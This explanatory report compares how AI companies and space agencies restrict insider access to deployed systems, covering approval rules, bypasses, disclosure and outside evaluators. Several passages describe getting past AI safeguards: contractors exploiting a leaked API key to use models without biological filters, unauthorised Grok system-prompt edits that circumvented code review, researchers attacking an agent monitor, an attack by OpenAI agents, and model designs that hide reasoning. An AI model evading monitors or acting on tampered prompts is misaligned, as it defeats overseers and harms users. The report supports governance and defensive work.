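# Who may interact with autonomous systems in AI and aerospace organisations: staff access, disclosure and the handling of bypassed procedures

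## What direct access to an autonomous system is, and why it is restricted

Direct access to an autonomous system is the ability to instruct or alter a machine that is already operating and that acts for stretches of time without a person choosing each step. One example is a spacecraft in orbit, whose computers carry out stored commands without anyone on the ground at the controls. Another is a large language model that answers customers or writes software. In both cases, a short message from someone with the right permissions can change what the machine does next, and the organisation that runs the machine limits who may send one. Space agencies have decades of practice at this, while AI companies are newer to it and have published less about their methods.

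Organisations typically choose which staff get access, ask a second person to agree before a risky action, record what people did, and give staff an official way to object. Employment law also protects some people who report wrongdoing or danger. Institutions have responded in very different ways to people who bypassed the procedure.

The people with such access are insiders. The usual American definition comes from *Defining Insider Threats*, published by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that advises on protecting critical systems. It covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, including contractors, vendors and repair staff. Even a former employee who merely remembers how things work would count. For setting permissions, it is more useful to define an insider narrowly, as an employee,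 a contractor or an embedded outsider (such as a visiting safety tester) who holds authorised access. Some security specialists would also count AI agents and machine accounts, but rules about disclosure and discipline only make sense for humans.

A system is deployed once people use it for its intended purpose, so an AI system can be deployed without being released to the public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use "internal deployment" for a system that only its developer can use. They expect a growing number of the most capable models to remain internal, some for their whole working life. A direct channel is any route by which a person can instruct or alter a deployed system.

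### Channels to a spacecraft

The command uplink is the radio link that carries instructions from the ground to the vehicle. Flight controllers for NASA's Space Shuttle, which flew until 2011, had to learn its uplink from a workbook, the Mission Operations Directorate's *Commanding 1102* (1988). A controller at a console in Houston selected a prebuilt command. A ground computer sent it by satellite to White Sands, New Mexico, and a relay satellite carried it from there to the Orbiter. The onboard computers then passed it to its target, such as a valve or an electrical relay. The crew could also send commands with switches and a keyboard, but NASA gave most of the commanding to the ground to reduce the crew's workload.

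Some commands took effect at once. Others, called two-stage commands, waited in an onboard buffer while the Orbiter sent a copy back to the ground. The execute signal went up only after a computer or a controller had compared the copy with the original. This check catches commands garbled by the radio link, but not commands that nobody should have sent, because those still match the original if they arrive intact.

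Software loads travel over the same link as ordinary commands, such as one to open a valve, but they change the data or instructions in the onboard computers. On the Shuttle, a single memory load could write up to 64 sixteen-bit words, starting at an address the sender chose. Other loads replaced the vehicle's estimate of its position and velocity, or the targets for the engine burn that would bring it home. A wrong valve command tends to show up quickly in the data the vehicle sends back, but a wrong number in memory may go unnoticed until the computers next need it.

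On a crewed mission, a controller can also change the vehicle over the voice link, by getting an astronaut to flip a switch instead of sending a command. Partly for this reason, NASA has traditionally put routine conversation with the crew through one person, the capsule communicator.

### Channels to an AI model

A language model consists of its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and the software that runs them. An insider can access it in five ways.

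- The system prompt is the standing text that an operator places ahead of anything a user types. Stix and colleagues note that an employee free to write it could tell the model always to act in that employee's own interest, and xAI's Grok 3 reportedly ran for a time under an instruction to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.
- The weights are the model itself. Someone who can copy them can run the model elsewhere with no safeguards around it, and someone who can replace the copy in service changes the model for every user at once.
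- Further training, or fine-tuning, means continuing to train a finished model on new examples. It alters behaviour without leaving any instruction a colleague could read. Some organisations appear to let staff make such variants freely, according to Stix and colleagues, who worry that the variants are hard to track and that other employees reuse them unchecked.
- Reduced-safeguard access is use of a model with some of its refusals or blocking filters switched off. There are good reasons for it. A tester cannot find out how much a model knows about pathogens if the model declines to answer, so, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company trains a variant of each production model that refuses less. It does not generally use these variants in Claude Code, its coding tool, where they would have more opportunity to do damage.
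- Tools are what turn a model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself. An insider who gives an agent a payment account, or permission to merge code, has enlarged what every later instruction to that agent can do.

Changes made through some of these routes are much easier to check afterwards than others. A reviewer can read a system prompt in a few minutes and restore the old one in seconds, but testers have to infer a change in the weights from how the model behaves. A prompt edit can still do harm, because one changed line applies to every conversation that starts after it.

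### A few consoles against thousands of users

Six console positions could send commands to the Shuttle. The Instrumentation and Communications Officer, who held one of them, either sent the commands or had authority over the positions that did, and a separate command position served as the backup. Several people will have filled each position over the shifts of a mission, so more than six people had access in total, but few could send commands at any one time, and everyone in the room knew who they were.

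Access is very different at an AI company. In February 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, as widely deployed inside the company for research, model training, security and safeguards, both with and without human operators. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the company's next risk report, says that roughly 50,000 outsiders also used Anthropic's models through human-feedback platforms, where paid workers converse with a model and rate its answers. From May 2025 to April 2026 those platforms ran without the filters against biological-weapons help. A later search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, this is a large group to have access with reduced safeguards, and outside vendors had vetted them, many with screening too weak to stop even a low-level threat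 actor.

Comparing six with 50,000 is a little unfair. People in the Shuttle's six positions could immediately alter the one vehicle everybody depended on, whereas a contractor who rates answers in a chat window cannot directly change the model other people are using. Those ratings affect the model only through later training, in which companies pool them with the ratings of many other contractors. The proper comparison would be with the people who can change a production system prompt or replace the weights, and that number is rarely public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records a cut in the human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but gives no figure before or after.

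Even with a fair count, the two fields differ because using a language model means commanding it, while commanding a spacecraft is a separate job from using its results. A scientist can work with a telescope's images for years without sending it a command. An employee who opens an internal model to fix some code is giving instructions to a deployed system, and if the model has tools, those instructions can affect the company's shared software. An AI company therefore can't simply limit commanding to a few operators. It has to decide which instructions, to which version of the model and with which tools, should get the controls NASA applied to every command.

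### Why organisations restrict access, and the terms they use

The obvious reason to restrict access is malice. Stix and colleagues give the illustration, without citing a case, of a rogue employee who tampers with the training of the next model to give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that persists in later generations and serves that employee. Access is also restricted because of mistakes, which are more ordinary. In August 2026 Anthropic was building controls to keep its own staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and CISA advises that organisations can reduce accidents but never prevent them completely.

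The same few terms appear in nearly every set of controls, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints and pay refunds, and an engineer maintains its system prompt.

Least privilege is the rule that each person gets only the access their current job needs, so the engineer can edit the prompt but has no access to the weights. If she keeps permission to edit permanently, even between jobs, she has standing access. The alternative is to request permission for each task and lose it when the task is done. Separation of duties splits a sensitive action so that no one person can request, approve and carry it out. The engineer drafts the new prompt, the head of customer service approves it, and a third colleague puts it into service. Two-person approval is a narrower rule, preferably enforced by the software, that a second authorised person must agree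 before the new prompt goes live.

Emergency access is a pre-arranged way to act without the normal approval. For example, if an agent starts refunding every customer at three in the morning, the engineer on call may change its prompt without waiting for approval, and a reviewer checks her actions the next day. The audit log records who did what and when. It must be stored where the engineer cannot alter it, because otherwise it cannot serve as proof of what she did.

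Anthropic had some of this in place for its weights by February 2026. A second employee had to approve requests for access, and users of privileged cloud accounts had to log in again every hour. The company also said its protections were not designed to hold against "sophisticated insiders", the group that insider controls most need to cover. It used the term for insiders who have persistent access to the systems that process the weights or can request it for a limited time.

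### Three kinds of bypass

A bypass is anything an insider does outside the official procedure, whatever the motive. It may be an unapproved command or change, such as a flight controller sending an instruction that the responsible officer has not cleared. It may be unapproved access, where the insider gets into a system or model without permission, even if they change nothing. Or it may be an unapproved disclosure, such as a tester passing an alarming result to a journalist or regulator without asking. One act can be two of these at once.

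The motive is much harder to establish than the kind. In the earlier refund agent example, the engineer, Joan, adds a line to the system prompt at 9:40 on a Friday evening without anyone else's approval: "Do not issue refunds. Tell customers that the refund tool is faulty."

If the tool works and Joan, who has just lost a promotion, wants to embarrass the company over a busy weekend, the line is sabotage. If the tool has begun to pay some customers twice, the colleague who approves changes has gone home, and Joan means to file the paperwork on Monday, she took a shortcut. If the tool has been charging people when it should pay them, Joan has reported this twice, her manager has told her to leave it alone, and she has decided that the customers ought to know, the line is a warning, and it is an unapproved disclosure as well as an unapproved change.

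The audit log holds the same entry in all three cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to test the refund tool and read Joan's earlier emails. Even then the answer may be mixed, because a person with a grievance can be right about the fault. Rex Booth, head of security at the software firm SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when the credentials are legitimate, it is very hard to distinguish malice from a simple mistake or a compromised account. It is therefore also possible that someone else was using Joan's account.

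CISA's categories don't settle it either, because they have no obvious place for an engineer who broke procedure to protect customers. CISA calls an insider who knows the rules and ignores them negligent, and it classes negligence as an unintentional threat, but Joan typed her line deliberately. It describes intentional threats as acts done for personal benefit or over a personal grievance. Its examples of sabotage include noncompliance with IT procedures, but only when the aim is harm.

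### Stopping misuse and stopping warnings

Controls that stop misuse can also stop warnings, and this problem recurs throughout the subject. In Joan's case, if the shop's software had enforced two-person approval, her line would never have gone live, whether she acted out of spite or conscience.

Stix and colleagues accept that limiting a powerful model to selected teams reduces the risk of misuse, but add that it may similarly weaken oversight of what those teams do with it. If only the leadership has access and strong non-disclosure agreements bind everyone involved, they expect little or no meaningful oversight. Audit logs that identify a thief also identify an employee who copied a test result for a regulator. CISA's list of the ways insiders do damage includes unauthorised disclosure of information, alongside espionage, terrorism and sabotage, and makes no exception for reporting danger.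 An organisation and its staff can also give very different accounts of the same conduct. According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI attributes its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 to mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers attribute it to the company putting corporate interests before safety.

Warnings and controls often serve the same end, so none of this makes a case for loose controls. According to The Next Web, an outsider told Anthropic in April 2026 about a leak in its human-feedback platforms. The company found that a handful of people working for its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly, and had used it to run models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which they could reach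 for about two weeks without its filters against biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had already been open for several weeks.

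## Deciding who gets access

An organisation can only restrict the channels it knows about, so it starts by listing every direct channel. In the earlier example, a shop's AI agent answers complaints and pays refunds. Any engineer there would list the system prompt, but she might forget the returns policy that the agent reads before each reply. Anyone who edits that policy also changes what the agent pays.

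The organisation lists each channel with the role that needs it. Roles are better than names because people change jobs and a list of names soon goes out of date. Each grant covers one task for a fixed period, and somebody withdraws it when the holder's role changes. The organisation repeats the whole exercise on a schedule. An invented list for the shop might look like this.

| Direct channel | Role that needs it | When access ends |
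|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Prompt engineer | After one change, or four hours |
| Largest refund the agent may pay by itself | Finance manager | After one change, or one hour |
| Returns policy that the agent reads | Customer service lead | When she leaves the role |
| Key that lets the shop's software call the model | No person; the software holds it | Every 90 days, and whenever someone who has seen it leaves |
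| Supplier's support account | Supplier's engineer, for a named fault | When the supplier closes the fault |

The returns policy is an exception because its owner edits it daily. Requiring a request for every edit would be impractical, so she keeps standing access. Most real lists will have a few rows like this, and they need more checking afterwards than the rest.

Organisations can easily overlook withdrawing access. Payroll will at least know when someone resigns, but when someone moves to another team, the new manager asks for new permissions and nobody has a reason to ask about the old ones. Even people who want to give up their access may not succeed. In The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a researcher says she still had access to an executive's email nearly a year after asking for it to be removed. A review every three months can also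 miss a channel that opens and closes within six weeks, so a new system, supplier or outside test should trigger its own review.

### Console positions and the voice to the crew

The Shuttle had only six command positions, with the Instrumentation and Communications Officer (INCO) in charge. The other five were radio communications, data communications, instrumentation, the payload officer and a payload control centre that might be at another site.

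Permission to write a command was separate from permission to send it. The flight dynamics officer, the guidance officer and the engineer for the onboard computers could each build or change a load at a terminal, but none of them held an uplink position. According to the Mission Operations Directorate, they were responsible for the content of their loads, while INCO and the payload officer were responsible for transmission. This division matched their expertise, since a communications specialist can't be expected to know whether a set of engine-burn targets is right.

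The computer in Houston also blocked remote payload centres from sending hazardous commands, meaning those that could lead to a dangerous or destructive situation. To send one, a centre had to call the command controller over a telephone-style voice loop and ask for the command to be enabled. This 1988 procedure granted permission for a single task. The restriction did not apply to the consoles in Houston, perhaps because colleagues there could see and hear each other.

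The INCO was in charge of the channel but not the mission. According to the *Instrumentation and Communications Officer (INCO) Console Handbook* (Miller, 2007), the officer reported to the flight director and recommended how to respond to faults, up to ending the flight early. The job was also tied to particular flights. The head of the INCO group assigned senior members to lead each one, and before launch the group reported whether its mission control team held the right certifications. An AI company could copy this fairly easily by giving permission to change a production model only to the person named to a duty position that week. Someone who held the position last year would no longer have permission.

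NASA treated speech to the crew in much the same way. It normally went through the capsule communicator, or CAPCOM, so controllers who disagreed had to settle the matter with the flight director before the crew heard anything. Otherwise an astronaut might hear two specialists give opposite instructions about the same switch. CAPCOM was usually a fellow astronaut, who knew how a request would sound to someone in the cabin. Some conversations did not go through CAPCOM, such as private medical ones with the flight surgeon.

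An uncrewed spacecraft has no crew to talk to, so all communication goes through the command link. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the mission controller on duty, whom colleagues call the ace, sends commands that engineers and scientists have prepared. At the European Space Agency's control centre in Darmstadt, a spacecraft operations manager leads each mission's team, and spacecraft controllers on shift send the commands following written procedures. These roles are at best rough equivalents of INCO. A probe far from Earth may run for weeks on stored commands, in which case the person who wrote them has more influence over the probe than the person who sent them. For such missions, the access list has to cover the planning software as well as the console.

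### What protection of the command link leaves open

NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2022) applies to all the agency's programmes and sets six requirements against deliberate interference. Half of them concern commanding:

- Missions must encrypt the whole path of a command, from the operations centre to its execution on the spacecraft. The encryption must meet at least the lowest level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment.
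- If the main command link uses encryption, any backup link must at least use authentication, which lets the spacecraft check that a message comes from a holder of the right key.
- Missions must keep sensitive facts about the link confidential. These can include how staff handle the keys, and the exact bit patterns of critical commands.

The remaining requirements are that missions survive the loss of outside navigation signals such as GPS, report interference they cannot explain, and train their staff to report it. NASA set its requirements because civil missions have had incidents on their command links, and because its own experiments on spacecraft at the end of their missions showed that those without encryption or authentication were particularly vulnerable.

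The encryption rule has exceptions. A spacecraft more than two million kilometres from Earth may use weaker protection on its radio link if full protection would be a serious burden and the threat is low. Cheaper, lower-priority missions may authenticate without encrypting if the spacecraft has no propulsion. That condition seems sensible, because an intruder cannot steer a satellite into another one if it has no engine. Balloons and sounding rockets are exempt.

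Link protection keeps strangers out but does almost nothing to restrict insiders, and none of the six requirements specifies which staff may send commands. Authentication proves that a message came from someone who holds the key, or more often from a computer that holds it for everyone in the control room. The spacecraft will therefore execute a ruinous command from an authorised controller, or from a visitor who sits down at a console its operator has left unlocked.

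Two parts of the standard come closer. NASA advises missions to protect the integrity of the process that generates commands, but a mission can comply with the standard without doing so. The confidentiality rule reduces the number of insiders who know the most dangerous commands. This matters most for hardware commands, which the spacecraft carries out on receipt without passing them through its flight software, so no onboard program could block them.

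### Standing access inside AI companies

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security drive that took priority over other work, including research, when the two conflicted. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its newest model was an attractive target for well-funded attackers, and its staff were running autonomous agents on a scale that ordinary access controls were not designed for. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

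The cut in standing access mentioned earlier was one result. It included automated accounts, which matters because an insider who controls a service's account can do whatever the service can do. Anthropic also retired some internal services that several teams had shared and required the remaining ones to verify each other's identity. All this information comes from the company itself. Without figures, an outsider can't tell whether it removed half the accounts or a tenth, but taking 150 engineers off its products is a significant sacrifice.

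Anthropic says the drive missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In the incidents it disclosed in July, models with their cyber safeguards deliberately turned off reached real computer systems because someone had left internet access open in an outside tester's environment. The company had also left its contractor platforms out of a risk assessment. Both oversights involved access through another organisation's staff, whom a list drawn from a company's own employee directory will tend to miss. Anthropic has since asked everyone who tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that include keeping the keys to the model outside the test environment and stating in every prompt which targets are in scope.

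Some of the remaining risk is human error. Anthropic was building controls to stop staff from running less protected agents by accident, but it did not describe their design. Such controls usually rely on defaults, so an engineer who starts an agent gets the protected version and has to request the less protected one by name and give a reason. This would catch someone who copied last month's settings, but not someone willing to invent a reason.

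General industry advice on access gives little detail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from an association of leading AI developers, recommends least privilege for both software and people. It also recommends avoiding credentials that never expire, keeping accurate, current records of who can reach which system, and giving outside testers a clearly scoped policy on what they may do with a model. The Forum based the brief on its members' publications and conversations with their security staff, and calls it a starting point. The brief sets no limit on how many people may have standing access to a model's weights, so a company could follow all of it and still give 500 people that access.

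*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a system could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professionals who put in a modest effort, and level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. Levels 4 and 5 are for operations by the most capable states, with level 5 for the targets those states want most. Stopping an employee who acts alone therefore requires level 3, though a higher level would presumably be needed if a foreign intelligence service had recruited and equipped that employee.

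These levels make a company's claims easier to judge. For example, Anthropic said in February 2026 that its protections were not designed to hold against sophisticated insiders, who are part of what level 3 covers. A company that reports only that it follows least privilege has not said whom it expects to stop.

### What shorter access saves and what it costs

A hypothetical example shows why security staff dislike standing access. Suppose 200 people have round-the-clock access to a system that holds model weights. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that amounts to 1,752,000 person-hours of access. If each person instead received 12 four-hour grants a year, the total would fall to 9,600 person-hours, a cut of more than 99%.

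The drawback is delay. Those 200 people now make 2,400 requests a year. If each request takes half an hour to answer, they lose six hours each, or 1,200 hours in total, which is about two-thirds of one person's working year. An approver who spends five minutes on every request uses another 200 hours, and most companies would accept that total.

However, the average doesn't show the longest waits. If one request in fifty comes at night and waits eight hours for someone to wake up, that is 48 long waits a year, and one of them may happen while a faulty agent is doing damage, so emergency access is needed. Slow approval also leads people to ask for longer grants than they need, or to borrow the session of a colleague who already has one, which makes the records wrong.

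The saving is smaller when people need the system often. If all 200 worked in it for eight hours a day, 230 days a year, access limited to their working hours would still add up to 368,000 person-hours, about a fifth of the original figure. The limit would at least block access at night, when a thief with a stolen password might prefer to use the system.

Organisations should first remove access from people who don't use it. Suppose the records show that 140 of the 200 people with access did not open the system last year. Removing them cuts the total by 70%, to 525,600 person-hours, without delaying anyone who uses the system.

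A 99% cut in hours of access does not mean a 99% cut in risk, because someone who intends to copy a file may need only one grant, and four hours is enough time. Short grants work best against stolen credentials and forgotten accounts, which an intruder can use only while they are live. They do less against a deliberate insider, though he has to request access and give a reason under his own name shortly before the file goes missing.

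### Outsiders with inside access

The principle of least privilege is hardest to apply to outside evaluators, because they look for what the company has overlooked and nobody can say in advance where that will be. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models and their risks, company computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they have the same level of access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

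The exclusions are customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (their internal design). In other respects the six have more freedom than staff do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to redact material in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

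Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access, and METR is so far the only one at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level, with the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report to review. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. These terms followed some bargaining. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

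The ban on asking about architecture is the term most open to dispute, because an evaluator's job may well require knowing the design. Least privilege would presumably keep the full design from many of Anthropic's own employees too, but only from those whose jobs do not require it. Companies now check their models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. According to The Wall Street Journal, safety researchers at OpenAI spent the summer of 2026 warning colleagues about designs that would reason for longer while writing down less. An evaluator who is barred from asking about architecture could learn of such a change only after the company had built it.

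Anthropic excludes this information because it considers the risk of a leak high. That is a fair worry, because evaluators often work for several competing companies and take what they learn at one to the next. A narrower rule might serve both sides by letting the company keep the design secret but requiring it to tell evaluators how much of a model's reasoning is not written out.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The evaluators have desks and laptops, as resident examiners do, but a bank does not choose its examiners. Reuters notes that experts worry about evaluators' independence when developers choose them. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about the limits on access. METR has continued its reviews since then, and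 in October and November it published assessments of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research.

OpenAI's pilot was much smaller. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour, and they found several new weaknesses. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. The scope of outside access had already caused disagreement within the company over the summer, when OpenAI asked METR to look into an attack by its agents. A vice president wanted to be sure that outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property, while a researcher worried that METR would see too little. The pilot suggests that narrow access can be enough to answer a narrow question, but two people could hardly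 have judged the company's risks as a whole in three weeks.

"Employee-like" access means whatever a given company's employees can see, so common terms would help. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information received | When it might suit |
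|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, grey-box | See some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A large rise in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Examine the internals in full, including the weights | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

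They intend the levels to define "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not define. METR's position at Anthropic does not match any row. It can question colleagues and use internal tools, which is more access than most evaluators have had, but it cannot ask about the architecture, which comprehensive information would include. That restriction may not keep the design secret. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with grey-box access could work out some of a model's dimensions from the probabilities it returns.

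Access also includes how much time evaluators are given. Charnock and colleagues list access periods ranging from less than a week before a release to more than 20 working days, and note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the period is too short, evaluators have no time to repeat tests, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous capability or report one that isn't there.

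Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopt the same levels and break them down by channel. Their table separates reading a model's internals from changing them, and lists system prompts, training data and computing hardware as further kinds of access. A company could use the table almost unchanged as a first draft of its own list of channels. The accompanying severity ratings deserve more caution because they come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project that Google supported, and reflect what those experts thought likely.

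Hurel and colleagues name access persistence as one danger, meaning that an evaluator's access to a system outlasts the evaluation. A company that wants deep and lengthy reviews will be tempted to leave accounts open between them. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving auditors temporary accounts that expire automatically, as other industries do. An evaluator who needs another month can still have it, but somebody has to approve the extension.

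## Requiring a second person before a command or change takes effect

Granting access for a short time limits when a person can use a system, but not what they do with it. Requiring a second person's approval before a command or change takes effect limits what they can do alone.

Many systems instead ask the same person to confirm, which is much weaker. A second click may catch a slip of the hand, but someone who has misread the situation will usually click again. In January 2018 an employee in Hawaii sent a false missile alert. According to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), the US Federal Communications Commission criticised the alert software partly because a single employee could both issue a real alert and confirm it. Drills and real alerts also used the same screens and the same confirmation wording.

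### One command from request to receipt

Viking Lander 1 touched down on Mars in July 1976, and by 1982 it was the last of NASA's four Viking spacecraft still working. Three of its four batteries were losing capacity, so engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) sent commands to drain and recharge them. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) reprints the timetable for one such transmission, sent on 5 September 1982 through a tracking station in Australia.

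| Step | Who held it | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Viking project, on advice from battery specialists | A change the lander does not need |
| Build | The small operations staff left on the mission | A sequence that does not do what the specialists wanted |
| Relay | A network engineer, who sent the commands to the station by teletype | A clash with the station's schedule |
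| Loading | Station staff, who typed the commands into a buffer | An incomplete or unreadable message |
| Validation | The Network Analysis Team, which called the buffer back and compared it | A typing mistake |
| Transmission | The station, with the analysis team confirming | A command that never left the antenna |
| Receipt | The project and the station, listening for the lander's signal | A command that never arrived or did not work |

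Most of the people in this chain were checking that the commands had been copied correctly. The teletype message listed nine commands for the first two transmissions, each a string of about 17 digits and letters. Comparing the buffer with the message catches a mistyped character but not an error in the message itself. Few of the people who handled those strings could have said what a command would do to the lander.

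Confirmation also came late. The Shuttle could return a copy of a command before executing it, but the Viking lander kept its transmitter off between passes, so the station sent commands without getting a reply. At 04:24 GMT the team could confirm that the station had sent the first batch. The lander's signal was not due until 05:14, by which time any mistaken command would already have reached it.

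During the main mission, three computers at JPL verified, transmitted and confirmed commands automatically. After JPL retired the computers, staff did this work by hand. Mudgway calls the manual process very susceptible to human error but adds that mistakes were rare. The log of passes from August 1980 to October 1982 lists only one pass lost because someone sent a wrong command.

### The command that silenced Viking 1

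On 19 November 1982 the same station sent the lander a new battery sequence, which drained the batteries to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. The lander's next signal did not arrive. The project declared an emergency the following day and at first suspected a switch that cuts the power when the voltage falls too low. By 26 November it had found that the new sequence had gone into the part of the computer's memory that held the pointing directions for the main antenna.

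The error had damaged the only route for a correction, because one of the lander's two receivers had already failed and the other worked only through that antenna. Engineers calculated that a strong signal might still reach the antenna from the side. They transmitted at 80 kilowatts, compared with 10 in September, and tried different polarisations.

Every step in the table from loading onwards could have worked perfectly, because the lander apparently received what the project meant to send. Before transmission, the procedure needed to compare the memory addresses the new sequence would fill with a map of the addresses already in use. That check belongs to the build step or to an independent reviewer of it. The relay engineer and the station staff had no reason to know the lander's memory layout.

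A simulation might also have caught the error. The project still had an old lander simulation program, which engineers used after the loss to work out where the antenna would be pointing. Running the November sequence through it beforehand could have shown the antenna turning away from Earth, if someone had thought to check the antenna while testing a battery command. People tend to test what they are changing, so a useful simulation also checks everything that should have stayed the same.

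On 9 December the team trying to restore contact with Viking Lander 1 discovered that the commands it had sent on three earlier days were useless because they lacked a required sequence of 256 bits. The manual procedure allowed at most 24 commands at a time, and each took two minutes to load and verify, so JPL eventually wrote software that could send 30 commands every 20 minutes. None of these attempts restored contact, and the project ended in March 1983. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), the public announcement in April, mentions possible failures of the spacecraft but not the overwritten memory.

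### The missing character on Phobos 1

The Soviet Union launched Phobos 1 towards Mars in July 1988. On 29 August, controllers sent it a software upload with a single-character error, and the spacecraft switched off its attitude control, the system that keeps it facing the right way (The Space Review). The solar panels drifted away from the Sun, the batteries ran down and contact ended (jatan.space, *A brief history of space missions lost to human errors*). Controllers noticed the silence on 2 September. In October, Roald Sagdeev, the head of the institute responsible, confirmed in a magazine interview that the omission of one character had caused the failure (summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The World*, 1988).

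The missing character produced a valid instruction to run a test routine, although such an error would normally produce nonsense. Engineers had used the routine to check the spacecraft on the ground, and nobody had disabled it or removed it from permanent memory. The spacecraft's operating system also had no safeguard against turning off attitude control in flight. It is much less clear who, if anyone, was supposed to read the upload before it was sent.

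Donald Norman, a design specialist at the University of California, San Diego, objected to *Science* magazine's account of the story as a controller's slip made fatal by bad luck. He argued that human error is about as predictable as electrical noise, which engineers already know how to handle by choosing codes in which a small corruption makes a valid message invalid, so that the receiver rejects it. Norman says people would have blamed the designers if radio interference had removed the same letter. Instead, the controller, who later tracked down the error himself, lost his role in operating the mission.

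Norman's remedy would have caught this error more reliably than a second reader, who can easily miss one absent letter in a long series of commands. However, codes that differ in more places have to be longer. Some codes in the Shuttle's format differed by only one bit. The Mission Operations Directorate gives the vehicle code as 010 for Columbia and 011 for Discovery, so one wrong bit could change one Orbiter's code into the other's, and the format relied on other checks to catch the error.

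His remedy would not have helped Viking, where every command was well formed and the problem was what the commands did. Software is good at finding malformed commands, so an organisation that uses its second person only for that check wastes most of what they could contribute. Someone who knows the vehicle is better at questioning what a correct-looking command will do.

### Taking a system-prompt change through the same steps

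Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants its refund agent to stop paying for goods returned after 60 days. The customer service lead requests the change and explains why. Joan, the engineer, drafts the new line of the prompt. She then runs 200 old complaints through the agent with both the old and new prompts, and lists every case where the outcome changed.

That list is the shop's closest equivalent to a spacecraft simulation. The new line looks harmless by itself, but the list will show whether the agent now also refuses refunds for faulty goods, which the law may require the shop to pay. The head of customer service reads both the line and the list to check that the change does what the lead asked for and changes nothing else. He doesn't need to know how a language model works to do this.

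The software should also automatically refuse an approval from the author's own account. It should confirm that the text going live matches the approved text exactly, so that Joan cannot get one version approved and install another. A third colleague puts the prompt into service for a small share of conversations before extending it to everyone. The colleague confirms receipt by reading back the running prompt and sampling an hour of replies, which is easier than confirming receipt on Mars.

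The test is less conclusive for a language model than for a spacecraft, because the same prompt can give different answers on different days and customers will ask things that none of the 200 complaints contained. Passing the test is a reason to approve a change, but the shop still has to monitor the agent afterwards.

### The Grok prompt incidents of 2025

The best-known prompt failures happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. The first was the February 2025 instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After users found it, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin wrote on X that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI then removed the instruction. If his account is right, xAI either had no approval rule for prompts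 or had one that its software did not enforce.

Early on 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*, somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok account on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. xAI said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the person had circumvented the company's existing code review for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change by the time it issued its statement the next day.

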